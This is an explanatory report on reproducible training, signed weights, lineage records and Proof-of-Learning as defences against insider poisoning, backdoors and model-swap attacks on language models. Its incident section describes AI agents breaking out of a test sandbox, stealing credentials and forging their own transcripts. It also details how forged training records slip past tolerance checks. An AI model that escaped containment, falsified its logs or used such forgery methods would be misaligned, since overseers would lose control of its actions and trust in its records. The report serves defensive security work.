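# Reproducible training runs and checkpoint integrity as checks against insider tampering

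## What an insider could change, and what a rerun could show

Reproducible training means training a machine-learning model so that someone else can repeat the process and get the same result. Checkpoint integrity means that a saved model is the one its developer meant to produce, with no secret or unauthorised changes. Software engineers do something similar with "reproducible builds", in which independent parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. Large language models are harder to check because the finished product is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote and nobody can read line by line. A reviewer can hope to find a malicious line of code in an ordinary program, but malicious behaviour that a model learned in training is scattered across its weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that the poisoned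 examples behind such behaviour may leave no obvious trace there.

People inside the laboratory are in the best position to plant such a habit. Most of the data that shapes a model's final behaviour comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. Someone with that access can also study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne count intelligence services among the likely attackers, since a state can recruit an employee or steal an employee's credentials. They rate states as more likely to try than insiders acting alone. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They also list AI agents, which might tamper with the training of their own successors, though they doubted that the models of the time were capable of it.

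### From base checkpoint to deployed file

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points, often with the state of the optimizer (the procedure that decides how far each weight moves at each step). Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, ends in a base checkpoint. Post-training covers everything after that and turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent with a particular manner and limits.

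Post-training starts with engineers collecting examples, filtering them and choosing the mixture. An insider could weaken the filter or add examples after it has run. The addition need not be large. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents were part of the pretraining data, which was far larger than any post-training set.

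In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. The code matters as much as the data, because a few extra lines in the program that feeds examples to the model could mix in a file that isn't on any list and delete it afterwards.

Reinforcement learning has more components that an insider could alter. The model attempts tasks and then trains on the text or actions it generates, which are called rollouts. A grader, often another model, scores each rollout, and the training code makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An insider could alter the tasks, the grader, the simulated computer an agent works on, or the rollouts as they move from the machines that generate them to the machines that train on them. For example, an insider could poison the model by raising the score of every answer that favours a certain company, without writing any training examples.

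Between stages, checkpoints sit in storage, where anyone with write permission could load one, train it briefly on other data and save it under the old name. Banerjee and Aarne worry little about crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because the model's error on held-out text would jump away from the logged curve. They worry more about a "model swap attack", in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. A well-made substitute need not cause any jump. An attacker could also swap the model at the very end, when the company copies the final file to the machines that serve customers. At that point, the attacker could also leave the weights alone and add the trigger for an existing backdoor to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

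### The claim under test

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of it changes. For example, a model might have three weights, stored as the whole numbers 412, 87 and 305. A toy hash starts with the first number. For each later number, it multiplies the current result by 31, adds that number and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The final result is 134. Changing the middle weight from 87 to 88 gives 165 instead, so anyone who wrote down 134 beforehand can see that the file is different.

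An attacker can also defeat the toy fingerprint. After raising the middle weight by one, they can lower the last weight by 31, from 305 to 274, and the fingerprint returns to 134. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256 bits, are designed to make this infeasible, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If one weight in a model of a trillion goes from 0.5 to 0.50390625, the next value in a common 16-bit format, one bit of the file changes and so do about half the bits of the hash. A mismatch between hashes therefore gives no information about the size of the change, which could be one rounding error or a complete replacement of the model.

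A developer makes a commitment to data by publishing a hash of it, or depositing the hash with someone else, before a check takes place. Any later change to the data can then be detected. The training transcript is the natural thing to commit to, because it contains everything needed to repeat a run, including the data in order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the intermediate checkpoints. The auditor, a person or body that had no part in the original run, replays it by repeating some or all of it from the transcript and comparing the results.

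With these terms the claim can take an exact form. Let W₀ be the approved base checkpoint, D the approved data in order, C the approved code and S the settings and seeds. The auditor runs the training and obtains new weights

W′ = Train(W₀, D, C, S)

and then compares hash(W′) with the hash of the deployed file. If they match, the two files are the same bit for bit, and so nothing outside the approved list has shaped the deployed weights. The conclusion concerns the weights and not the history of the building. An insider may have tampered with a branch that the company later threw away. If every bit of the deployed file is nevertheless what the approved inputs yield, that tampering is not in the model.

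The inference rests on a number of premises, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in them.

1. The base checkpoint is sound. A replay of post-training begins from W₀, so a backdoor from pretraining sits in the auditor's copy and in the deployed copy alike.
2. The transcript is complete. For reinforcement learning it has to cover the graders and the simulated environments. The auditor also has to generate the rollouts afresh, or have some other proof of their origin, since otherwise an insider could slip poisoned text in under the name of rollouts.
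3. The developer made its commitments before anyone had a reason to adjust them, and the insider cannot rewrite them. An attacker who controls both the weights and the record can simply make the two agree.
4. The same inputs give the same bits. In ordinary practice they do not, because parallel hardware adds numbers in varying order and rounds differently each time.
5. The auditor's own machines, libraries and compilers are free of the attacker's changes. If the auditor borrows the developer's compromised software, the replay will faithfully reproduce the compromise.
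6. The hash that the auditor compares comes from the weights that customers actually use, for as long as they use them, and someone checks the system prompt separately.
7. Approval means something. Poisoned data that a reviewer has approved goes into the replay along with everything else, and so does data that a dishonest executive has approved.

Given the premises, a match rules out sabotage. A mismatch is harder to interpret because either sabotage or a rounding error could cause it, and without determinism the cause is nearly always a rounding error. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an auditor who cannot reproduce a run will struggle to rule out foul play.

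Even with all seven premises in place, the claim is narrow. If the inference holds, an insider's poison has to be somewhere in the approved record, usually with a name and a date beside it. Reviewers can then look for it in the code and data instead of in the model's weights. Reading code and data is slow, but people can do it with the help of existing programs, whereas nobody has solved the problem of finding a hidden behaviour in a trillion weights.

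### Sabotage, subversion and three levels of security

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by their aim into model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and model subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a systematic political slant, which evaluators can find by asking the model many political questions. Basic backdoors are harder to find because they stay dormant until their trigger appears. The most severe form is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of someone the developer has not authorised. The most sophisticated secret loyalties need no trigger.

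The distinction between sabotage and subversion affects whether a rerun is worth the money. Sabotage tends to show in benchmarks and performance monitoring, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing it without rerunning the training. A good subversion attack doesn't change benchmark results. An exact rerun doesn't rely on the model's behaviour to detect tampering, so it would expose an unlisted backdoor example as readily as an unlisted change that ruined the model.

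Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, an essay about how hidden loyalties in AI systems could help someone seize power, describes three levels of protection a company might have. At all three levels, the company audits the trained model by testing its behaviour and examining its internals, but the other safeguards differ.

| | Stops anyone swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt | Records all training data in a tamper-proof way |
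|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Not reliably | No |

The essay's author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C, but offers no survey or inside evidence. If the suspicion is right, an attacker has little reason to poison data. The easiest route to a secretly loyal model would be to fine-tune or prompt one separately and swap it in, so that the version in use is never audited. The author calls this purely an information security problem that better machine-learning techniques cannot solve, and would give it only about 5 per cent of new research effort, against 55 per cent for Plan B and 40 per cent for Plan A. The author also expects Plan B to prove insufficient eventually, and thinks Plan A is more likely than not by the time the danger becomes catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering needed to track data.

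Replay belongs at Plan A, the highest level. Plan A calls for a tamper-proof record of all the data, but such a record protects only what someone entered in it. If the training code read an extra file and never logged it, the file would be missing even from a tamper-proof log. A replay tests for such omissions, because the hashes will differ if the log lacks something that affected the weights. At Plan C, an expensive replay would waste money, since it would verify a file that might not be the one in use.

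Preventing a model swap also takes much less work than rerunning training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies periodically compare the hash of the model they are serving with a reference hash, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces, and that several people authorise each deployment. The hash check works because a finished model's weights are fixed, whereas during training they change at every step, so there is no stable reference to check against. Companies could store the weights, gradients, optimizer state, seeds and data batch at every training step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to run into serious storage limits. They also describe deterministic training that outsiders can repeat and audit as promising, but say it needs further research.

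### Two incidents

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in one of its research projects. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging deliberate tampering with code in June and July 2024. The company said that its commercial models were unharmed and that online reports exaggerated the incident by claiming it had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost more than $10 million. Anonymous posts gave further technical details, including changes to random seeds, the optimizer and the data-loading code, but these remain rumour.

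By the company's account, this was sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne leave this kind of sabotage outside their scope, though they think attacks on training infrastructure are quite plausible. Whether a log would have helped depends on how the changes were made. Version control would have recorded the author and time of any edits made through it, but not edits made directly to shared software on the cluster. Comparing the installed files with approved hashes would have revealed those. A deterministic replay on clean machines would also have located the first step at which the sabotaged run diverged from the correct one. A replay on the same cluster, with the same altered library, would have matched the sabotaged run and given false reassurance. If the interference consisted partly of killing other people's jobs, those jobs would have no final weights to compare, and only records of who ran which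 command would help.

The attackers in the second case were AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards off, when agents running on the models broke out of their test environment. Their intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, received most of the attention, but the events more relevant to checkpoint integrity took place on OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to the company's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine. At 17:00 an agent replaced the programs that answered for a live test target with its own, which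 gave it control of endpoints that other agents were connecting to. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

The logs worked here, at least in that the alert came before the worst of the incident, but the first shutdowns came five and a half hours after the alert. The company's table of key events lists no change to model weights or training data. Replaying a training run would therefore have found nothing, because the agents altered the programs used to test a model. Hashes of those programs, stored where the agents could not write, would have caught the substitution.

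Ten days earlier, an agent had begun an attack that bears on the premise about the auditor's software. OpenAI's research machines fetched software packages through a shared internal service called Artifactory. The agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to make the service take a container image, a packaged bundle of software, from a source the agent controlled and store it under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job loaded it. If an auditor's replay had requested that image by name, it would have received the agent's version. A request by the trusted image's hash would have failed, as it should.

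The report also describes an incident during a training run. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, the unreleased model whose agents set up a similar message board in July had been through training while the earlier board and the internet access were available. Rollouts from that period could have drawn on messages and web pages that nobody had approved as inputs. A list of the approved tasks would have looked normal. A deterministic replay in a sealed environment would have diverged from the original at the first rollout that used a note or a web page, which would have given an auditor a place to start looking.

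*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, helps show how far a log can be trusted. It mainly covers 7 to 13 July and excludes the events of 19 July, so the account of that day comes only from OpenAI. METR found that agents had researched ways to edit, delete or fake the transcripts of their own work because they mistakenly believed the test's scorer would read them. One method succeeded in making the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small. A tamper-proof archive would have preserved these forgeries, because the transcripts were already false when they were written. An auditor who reran the recorded command from the same starting state might have caught them if the command actually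 run had produced a different output.

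## Signed weights and lineage records: OpenSSF Model Signing and Atlas

Comparing a deployed file with a reference hash works only if an insider cannot replace the reference too. A digital signature protects the reference. The signer computes the signature from the data and a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Only the holder of the private key can make a valid signature.

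### From a folder of files to a signed manifest

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A model usually comes as a folder containing several large weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. The signing program hashes every file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file so that the model's files stay unchanged (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

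Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file is signed separately, people could mix signed files from different versions. An attacker could pair this month's weights with last year's configuration, and every signature would still be valid. To check a model against a signed manifest, a user rehashes the files, compares each hash with the manifest and verifies its single signature. Red Hat demonstrates this on a small IBM model, which fails verification after its configuration file is deleted.

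Signing a model takes little time. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) describes the signing library and reports timings from a large server. Llama-3.1-8B, a 30-gigabyte folder, took 1.5 seconds to hash and sign. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent reading the disk and hashing. The signature itself added about 0.6 seconds. To save time, the library splits large files into one-gigabyte chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel and then hashes the list of results.

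A signing key that lasts for years is worth stealing, and few developers look after keys well. OMS therefore recommends Sigstore, a set of free signing services, which works with keys that last for minutes:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that confirms who they are.
2. The signer's computer generates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the signer's identity, typically for ten minutes.
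4. The computer signs the manifest with the private key, which it no longer needs afterwards.
5. It sends the signature, the certificate and the hash to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but is built so that nobody can quietly change old ones.
6. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log, and the signer publishes this proof with the model.

OMS also accepts ordinary long-lived keys and certificates. Signatures made that way do not go into the public log.

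### Why nobody can quietly change an old log entry

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines any number of hashes into one. The toy hash from the previous section (multiply by 31, add the next number, keep the remainder after division by 997) can illustrate this.

Suppose the log has entries for four signed files, with hashes 134, 502, 77 and 640. The log combines the first two into 668 and the last two into 36. It then combines 668 and 36 into 804, the root.

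```
            804
          /     \
       668       36
      /   \     /   \
    134   502  77   640
```

Someone can confirm that the third file is in the log without having the other files. The log supplies the hashes 640 and 668. The checker combines 77 with 640 to get 36, then 668 with 36 to get 804, and compares 804 with the published root. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the log, and about 20 are enough for a million entries.

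If the log's operator later changes the third entry from 77 to 78, the number above it becomes 67 and the root becomes 835, so anyone who recorded the old root, 804, can see that something has changed. Adding entries also changes the root. Suppose four more entries arrive, and their half of the tree comes to 250. Combining 804 with 250 gives a new root of 249. A watcher who kept the old root can ask for the 250, repeat the calculation and confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the operator had altered the third entry, the new root would be 213 instead of 249, and the check would fail. With the toy hash, the operator could still pass the check by replacing 250 with an invented number that combines with 804 to give 213, but the operator could not do this with SHA-256.

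All of this depends on someone outside having kept an old root. The operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, so watchers need to compare the roots they receive. A laboratory that wants to keep its training runs private can use a private Sigstore installation, but then its own administrators run the log, and one of them could rebuild the whole tree. Sending each day's root to an outside body would prevent this. The root is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the weights.

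Even a perfect log reveals a false signature only after it has been made. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace the idea to Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, introduced after the certificate company DigiNotar was hacked in 2011. The log lets a website's owner find a bad certificate but doesn't stop one from being issued. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reports that Chrome found no rogue certificates in the logs after eight keys belonging to eMudhra, another certificate company, were compromised. A search like that is reassuring only if browsers refuse certificates that are missing from the log. Likewise, searching a log of model signatures is reassuring only if the software that loads models refuses those whose signatures are missing from it.

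### Who signs models

NVIDIA is the biggest user to describe its practice in detail. According to its *Model Signature Verification*, it signs every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, an online store of models and software. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* dates this practice to March 2025. Customers check the signatures against NVIDIA's own certificate. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but its *Signature verification* still labels the feature experimental. Red Hat's *Predictable AI* describes signing as a step in the pipeline that packages its validated models. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists the Canadian AI company Cohere as another adopter.

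OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google tried on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and logs the event. Automatic signing seems wise given how rarely publishers have signed voluntarily. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign uploads with their own keys, but research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found such signatures on fewer than 2 per cent of its models.

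All these organisations sign models that other people download, and they worry mainly about what might happen to a file on its way to the user. An insider acts earlier than that. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so if someone had tampered with the weights the week before, the tampered version would carry a valid NVIDIA signature.

### Recording where a checkpoint came from

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, separates integrity claims from provenance claims. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, and a provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model. Both end with the words "as attested by identity A", and the reader has to decide whether to trust A. A lineage record is a chain of provenance claims that runs from the raw data to the deployed file.

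An early form of the idea came from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) proposed putting a whole training run into one hash tree. The leaves hold the design of the network, its starting weights, the training method with its settings and random seeds, a hash of each training example, and the order in which the examples went in. The developer signs the root. An auditor then makes four checks:

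- that the signature is genuine;
- that the supplied information hashes to the signed root;
- that the training data matches the hashes in the tree;
- that training the network again from this information gives the same final weights.

The first three checks require almost no computation. The fourth requires as much as the original training, but it is the only one that tests whether the recorded data and method actually produced the weights. Berghoff assumed that repeating the training would give identical weights. The tree's suggested contents omit the hardware type and software library versions, both of which can change the result, although Berghoff allowed for additions.

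To save money, Berghoff also suggested storing intermediate checkpoints in the tree and rerunning a random selection of the intervals between them. If an attacker has falsified *a* of *m* intervals and the auditor reruns *v*, the attacker escapes with a probability of about

(1 − a/m)^v

If 5 of 2,500 intervals are false and the auditor reruns 50, the attacker escapes detection about 90 per cent of the time. The auditor would have to rerun about 37 per cent of the intervals to catch the same attacker 90 per cent of the time. An attacker could also put all the poisoned data into one much longer interval and record it as having the ordinary number of training steps. With 50 reruns, the auditor would miss that single false interval 98 per cent of the time.

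Intel's Atlas relies on trusted hardware instead of a rerun. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) designed it for companies that don't fully trust the owners of the computers they rent. A small program runs beside each stage, such as data preparation, training or evaluation. It hashes the stage's inputs and checks them against a log of known good values. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory is closed to the rest of the machine, including its administrator. The hardware hashes the software it loads there. When the stage ends, the program hashes the outputs and signs a record of the inputs, outputs and software with a key generated inside the protected environment.

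Each new record also contains the hash of each input's record. For example, the fine-tuning record contains the hash of the data-preparation record. If someone later edits the earlier record to hide a dataset, its hash no longer matches the one in the fine-tuning record. All the records go into an extended version of Rekor. A verifier can start at the deployed model and follow the hashes back to the raw data, checking that the expected parties carried out the expected stages in the expected order.

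Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype of Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a search-ranking model built on models of about two billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the results are a poor guide to a frontier run because the prototype protects only the main processor, whereas large models train on thousands of graphics processors. The researchers leave distributed training to later work. OpenSSF has set up a group to extend Atlas and connect it to OMS.

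### A checkpoint swapped after its evaluation

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on Monday and releases it on Thursday. An insider can write to the checkpoint folder but cannot sign records for the training or evaluation teams.

| Day | Event | Hash of the stored file | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Fine-tuning finishes | 7c41… | Training produced 7c41… |
| Tuesday | Evaluators test the checkpoint and pass it | 7c41… | Evaluators passed 7c41… |
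| Wednesday | The insider trains the checkpoint on 300 more examples and saves it under the old name | e09b… | None |
| Thursday | The release system prepares to copy the file to the serving machines | e09b… | Not yet written |

Comparing Tuesday's record with a new hash of the file on Thursday reveals the swap. Comparing the two signed records with each other does not, because they agree and both are true. The release system has to compute the new hash itself from the file's bytes, make the comparison, and stop the release if the hashes differ. It can't rely on a hash from a note in the same folder, since the insider could have updated the note. The check also requires that the insider can't change the release system.

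Nobody else is well placed to notice, since the evaluators finished on Tuesday. If the company signs its models only at publication, it will sign e09b, and every customer who downloads the model will see a successful verification. (Customers who use a model over the internet never get the file, so they need other proof of which weights they are using.) The Coalition for Secure AI describes this opportunity for "a malicious or compromised insider" between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

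If the insider had acted on Monday night, the release system would have found nothing wrong, because the evaluators would have tested and passed the poisoned version. To catch the change, they would have had to compare their copy with the training record before they started. Each team therefore needs to check what it receives. In its announcement of the first stable version of the signing library, Google recommends verifying a model before every use, including as the starting point for more training.

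Companies often compress weights into a format with fewer bits before serving them. This makes Thursday's comparison harder because compression changes the hash of an untampered file too. An insider could pass off the poisoned file as a compressed copy of the approved one. The company could evaluate the compressed file instead, or it could keep a signed record of the compression and have a second machine repeat it. Repeating it is practical because compression takes far less computing than training.

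### True hashes in a false record

Now suppose the insider works on Monday, inside the fine-tuning job. The approved dataset has 50,000 examples, and the altered training program also reads 300 more from a file that is not on the list. The program then records the hashes of the base checkpoint, the approved dataset and the new weights. All three hashes are correct and the signature is valid. The evaluators and customers receive exactly the file that training produced.

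Checking the hashes cannot expose this. The hash of a dataset has no relation to the hash of the weights trained on it, so an auditor who has both hashes cannot tell whether the weights were trained on that dataset. A valid signature identifies who vouched for a file, and a lineage record lists the inputs that a person or program reported. Google says its guarantee assumes that the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised", which excludes much of the insider threat.

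Atlas narrows the gap by having software write the record instead of the person who runs the training. Spoczynski and colleagues include producers who omit or misdescribe their inputs among the threats, and argue that automatic tracking will expose them. It can if the tracking program detects every file that the job reads. But a few lines of training code could generate the 300 poisoned examples from a template without reading an extra file. The record would then be complete and accurate, and only somebody who read the code would find the poison.

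Whole records can also go missing, even from a tamper-proof log. The OMS developers' next format may put all the signed statements about a model in one file, one per line. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the work, acknowledges in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that somebody could delete a line. An insider might delete the line recording a failed safety test. The release system can guard against this by checking each model against a fixed list of required records and refusing any model that lacks one. The chain can also expose an unrecorded round of training between two recorded stages, because the output of one stage would differ from the input of the next, but extra training inside a recorded stage would not cause this mismatch.

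Attackers can also get a genuine signature. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, whose customers received malicious code under a valid company signature. Short-lived keys are less useful to steal, but they shift the risk to the login. Nesbitt's survey *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) observes that a software registry signs a release pushed with a stolen token the same way it signs a genuine one. According to *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, a flaw in Sigstore allowed an attacker with a single stolen login token to make valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

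A public log lets the victim of a stolen login notice signatures they didn't make, if they check it. It helps less against an employee who misuses their own login, because the entry looks like ordinary work. It doesn't help against the theft of a long-lived key if customers accept signatures that aren't in the log.

The usual response is to have the release system accept a hash only when two employees from different teams have signed it, each with their own credentials. This is in line with Banerjee and Aarne's advice on deployments. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly argues that an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to compromise several systems, such as the machines that produce the model and the service that issues signing certificates.

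Two signatures protect better than one only if the signers work independently. Each should compute the hash on a separate machine, since a colleague who simply approves the hash shown on the screen provides no independent check. They also need separate credentials. If both approvers had kept their keys in the store of secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July, a single intruder could have signed as both of them. Hardware keys that require a physical touch would make this harder, and OMS has supported hardware keys since version 1.1.

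Two careful approvers can confirm that the hashes match, that reviewers have read the code and that the listed dataset is the one the company approved, but they cannot tell from the weights whether the training job used anything else. To check that, somebody has to repeat at least part of the training computation.

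## Spot checks of training records: from Proof-of-Learning to Proof-of-Training-Steps

Berghoff's plan to save money by rerunning only some of the intervals between checkpoints requires each rerun to give identical weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a check without this requirement.

Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning for disputes over stolen models. If someone steals a finished model and claims to have trained it, the real owner can respond by producing the training record. The thief has the final weights but not the record, and the scheme was meant to make forging one take at least as much computation as training the model honestly. Later researchers used the same idea to catch trainers who lie about their data, and then insiders who plant backdoors.

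### Replaying a segment

Under Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves the weights every *k* steps. The trainer also logs which examples went into each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales how far the weights move at each step. The auditor chooses a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains for *k* steps on the logged examples and accepts the segment if

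d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

Here Wₜ₊ₖ is the recorded checkpoint at the end of the segment, and W′ₜ₊ₖ is the checkpoint the auditor gets by rerunning the segment from the recorded checkpoint Wₜ. The function d measures the distance between two sets of weights, usually as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance, δ, is the largest distance the auditor will attribute to noise in an honest run.

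For example, suppose a model has three weights, recorded as 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, and the auditor's replay gives 0.51, −0.20 and 0.08. The distance is √(0.01² + 0² + 0.02²), or about 0.022. With a tolerance of 0.03 the segment passes, although the two files would have unrelated hashes. Jia and colleagues considered storing hashes of the checkpoints to save space but decided against it for this reason, so the trainer has to keep every checkpoint in full.

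To measure how much noise an auditor would have to tolerate, the researchers trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The run made 200 passes through the data, each with 390 steps. Their unit of distance was the gap between two finished models trained separately from different random starts. Replaying one step gave an error of about 0.001 units. Replaying all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and data order, gave an error of 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would. Turning on the deterministic options in PyTorch, the training software, reduced this error to 0.569 but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The options made no such difference on the larger ResNet-50.

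Segments therefore have to be short and numerous. Jia and colleagues had the auditor check only the few largest weight changes in each pass through the data. They reasoned that a thief would probably train a new model briefly from a random start, then splice the stolen model onto the end. In their tests the splice changed the weights far more than any genuine update, so checking the largest change in each pass would find it, while checking the same number of steps at random would find it only once in 390 attempts.

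The auditor also checks the weights that training started from. If they were randomly initialized, a statistical test can show whether they look random. If they came from an existing checkpoint, as in all post-training, that checkpoint needs its own verified training record.

### How false records pass

Zhang and colleagues broke the scheme in 2022. Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had designed it, then broke it with less computation in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Both attacks rely on the tolerance.

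Suppose a thief picks random starting weights that are 1 unit away from the stolen model, and the auditor's tolerance is 0.008. The thief places 250 invented checkpoints along the straight line between the two, each 0.004 from the next, and logs a learning rate close to zero. When the auditor replays a segment, the weights barely move, so they finish about 0.004 from the next recorded checkpoint, which is within the tolerance. Every segment passes this way, although no training has taken place and the logged data can be random.

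Fang and colleagues tried this against an auditor who checked every segment with a tolerance of 0.008, and the false records passed on both CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. Inventing each checkpoint took less computation than running the model once on a batch of data. Tightening the tolerance helps little, because the thief can place the checkpoints closer together. An auditor who tightens it too far will also reject honest trainers.

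Zhang and colleagues had already found the same gap with a more laborious method. They altered the training images until replaying training on them hardly changed the weights. Fang and colleagues report that this worked only with widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance, such as checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of 0.1 units on CIFAR-100. The attack failed when they cut both the spacing and the tolerance by a factor of ten, which an auditor can also do.

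Checking only the largest updates is also a weakness. If the auditor checks the five largest in each pass, a forger can make five genuine updates with a very large learning rate and invent the rest. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this attack and suggested adding some random checks. Fang and colleagues carried out the attack successfully. They argue that checking a selection of segments is as good as checking them all only if any false segment would also make one of the selected segments fail, and nobody knows how to choose such a selection.

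They did find a partial repair, which is to scale the tolerance to the size of the update:

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded change in the weights over a segment, g′ is the change in the auditor's replay, the double bars stand for length, and α is a number the auditor chooses. In the example above, g has length 0.004 and g′ has length close to zero, so the tolerance is also close to zero and the segment fails. With α set to 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time.

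### Why tolerance helps an insider more than a thief

An insider is in a better position than the thief to forge a training record. The company pays for the training, so the expense of forgery doesn't matter to the insider. Nearly everything in the record can also be true, so the insider only has to hide the small difference that the poison makes.

The scaled tolerance is loose enough to allow this. With α at 1, the recorded update can differ from the auditor's by almost its own length and point up to 60 degrees away from it. That is strict enough to expose a thief who did no training, but an insider who trained on the approved data plus a little poisoned data would pass easily.

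Small deviations can also add up, because the auditor starts each replay from the recorded checkpoint and accepts whatever happened before it. Suppose a record has 200 segments and the tolerance is 0.008 units per segment. An insider who pushed the weights that far in the same direction in every segment would move them 1.6 units in total, more than the distance between two unrelated models. Training would probably undo some of this, and noise from honest training would use up part of the tolerance. Even so, passing every segment only weakly limits how far the final model can be from the one the approved data would have produced.

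Fang and colleagues proved that for any share of honest steps the auditor wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. Setting the tolerance there, just above the noise in honest training, requires an exact description of that noise. Nobody has one, and the noise varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training. Even that tolerance would miss poisoning that moved the weights by less than the noise does. They concluded that nobody could yet prove a check of this kind secure.

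Three years later, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the weakness in replay-based schemes remained unfixed. In their own scheme, the auditor works backwards from the checkpoints, without looking at the training data, to create synthetic images that would produce similar weight changes. The auditor then trains new models on those images and tests them on real ones. If several people claim a model, the one whose record yields the most accurate new models wins. The honest record always won with 500 or 1,000 synthetic images, beating the best forgery by a factor of 1.07 to 1.41, but a forger sometimes won with 10 or 100.

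This is progress for ownership disputes but doesn't help much against insiders. A company checking its own model has no rival records to rank, and a record of mostly honest training would yield good synthetic images whether or not a few hundred poisoned examples were hidden in it.

### Tying a run to its data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a harder goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The trainer has to convince the auditor that a particular dataset produced the weights, and the check should withstand any computationally feasible attack, including ones that take more compute than the original training.

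One danger is that a dishonest trainer could find a second, innocent dataset that appears to explain the same weights. To prevent this, the trainer has to derive the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins one hash to the next. The last term, r, is a random number the trainer picks, which allows several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines the model's starting weights, the order of the examples, and which examples the trainer holds back for comparison.

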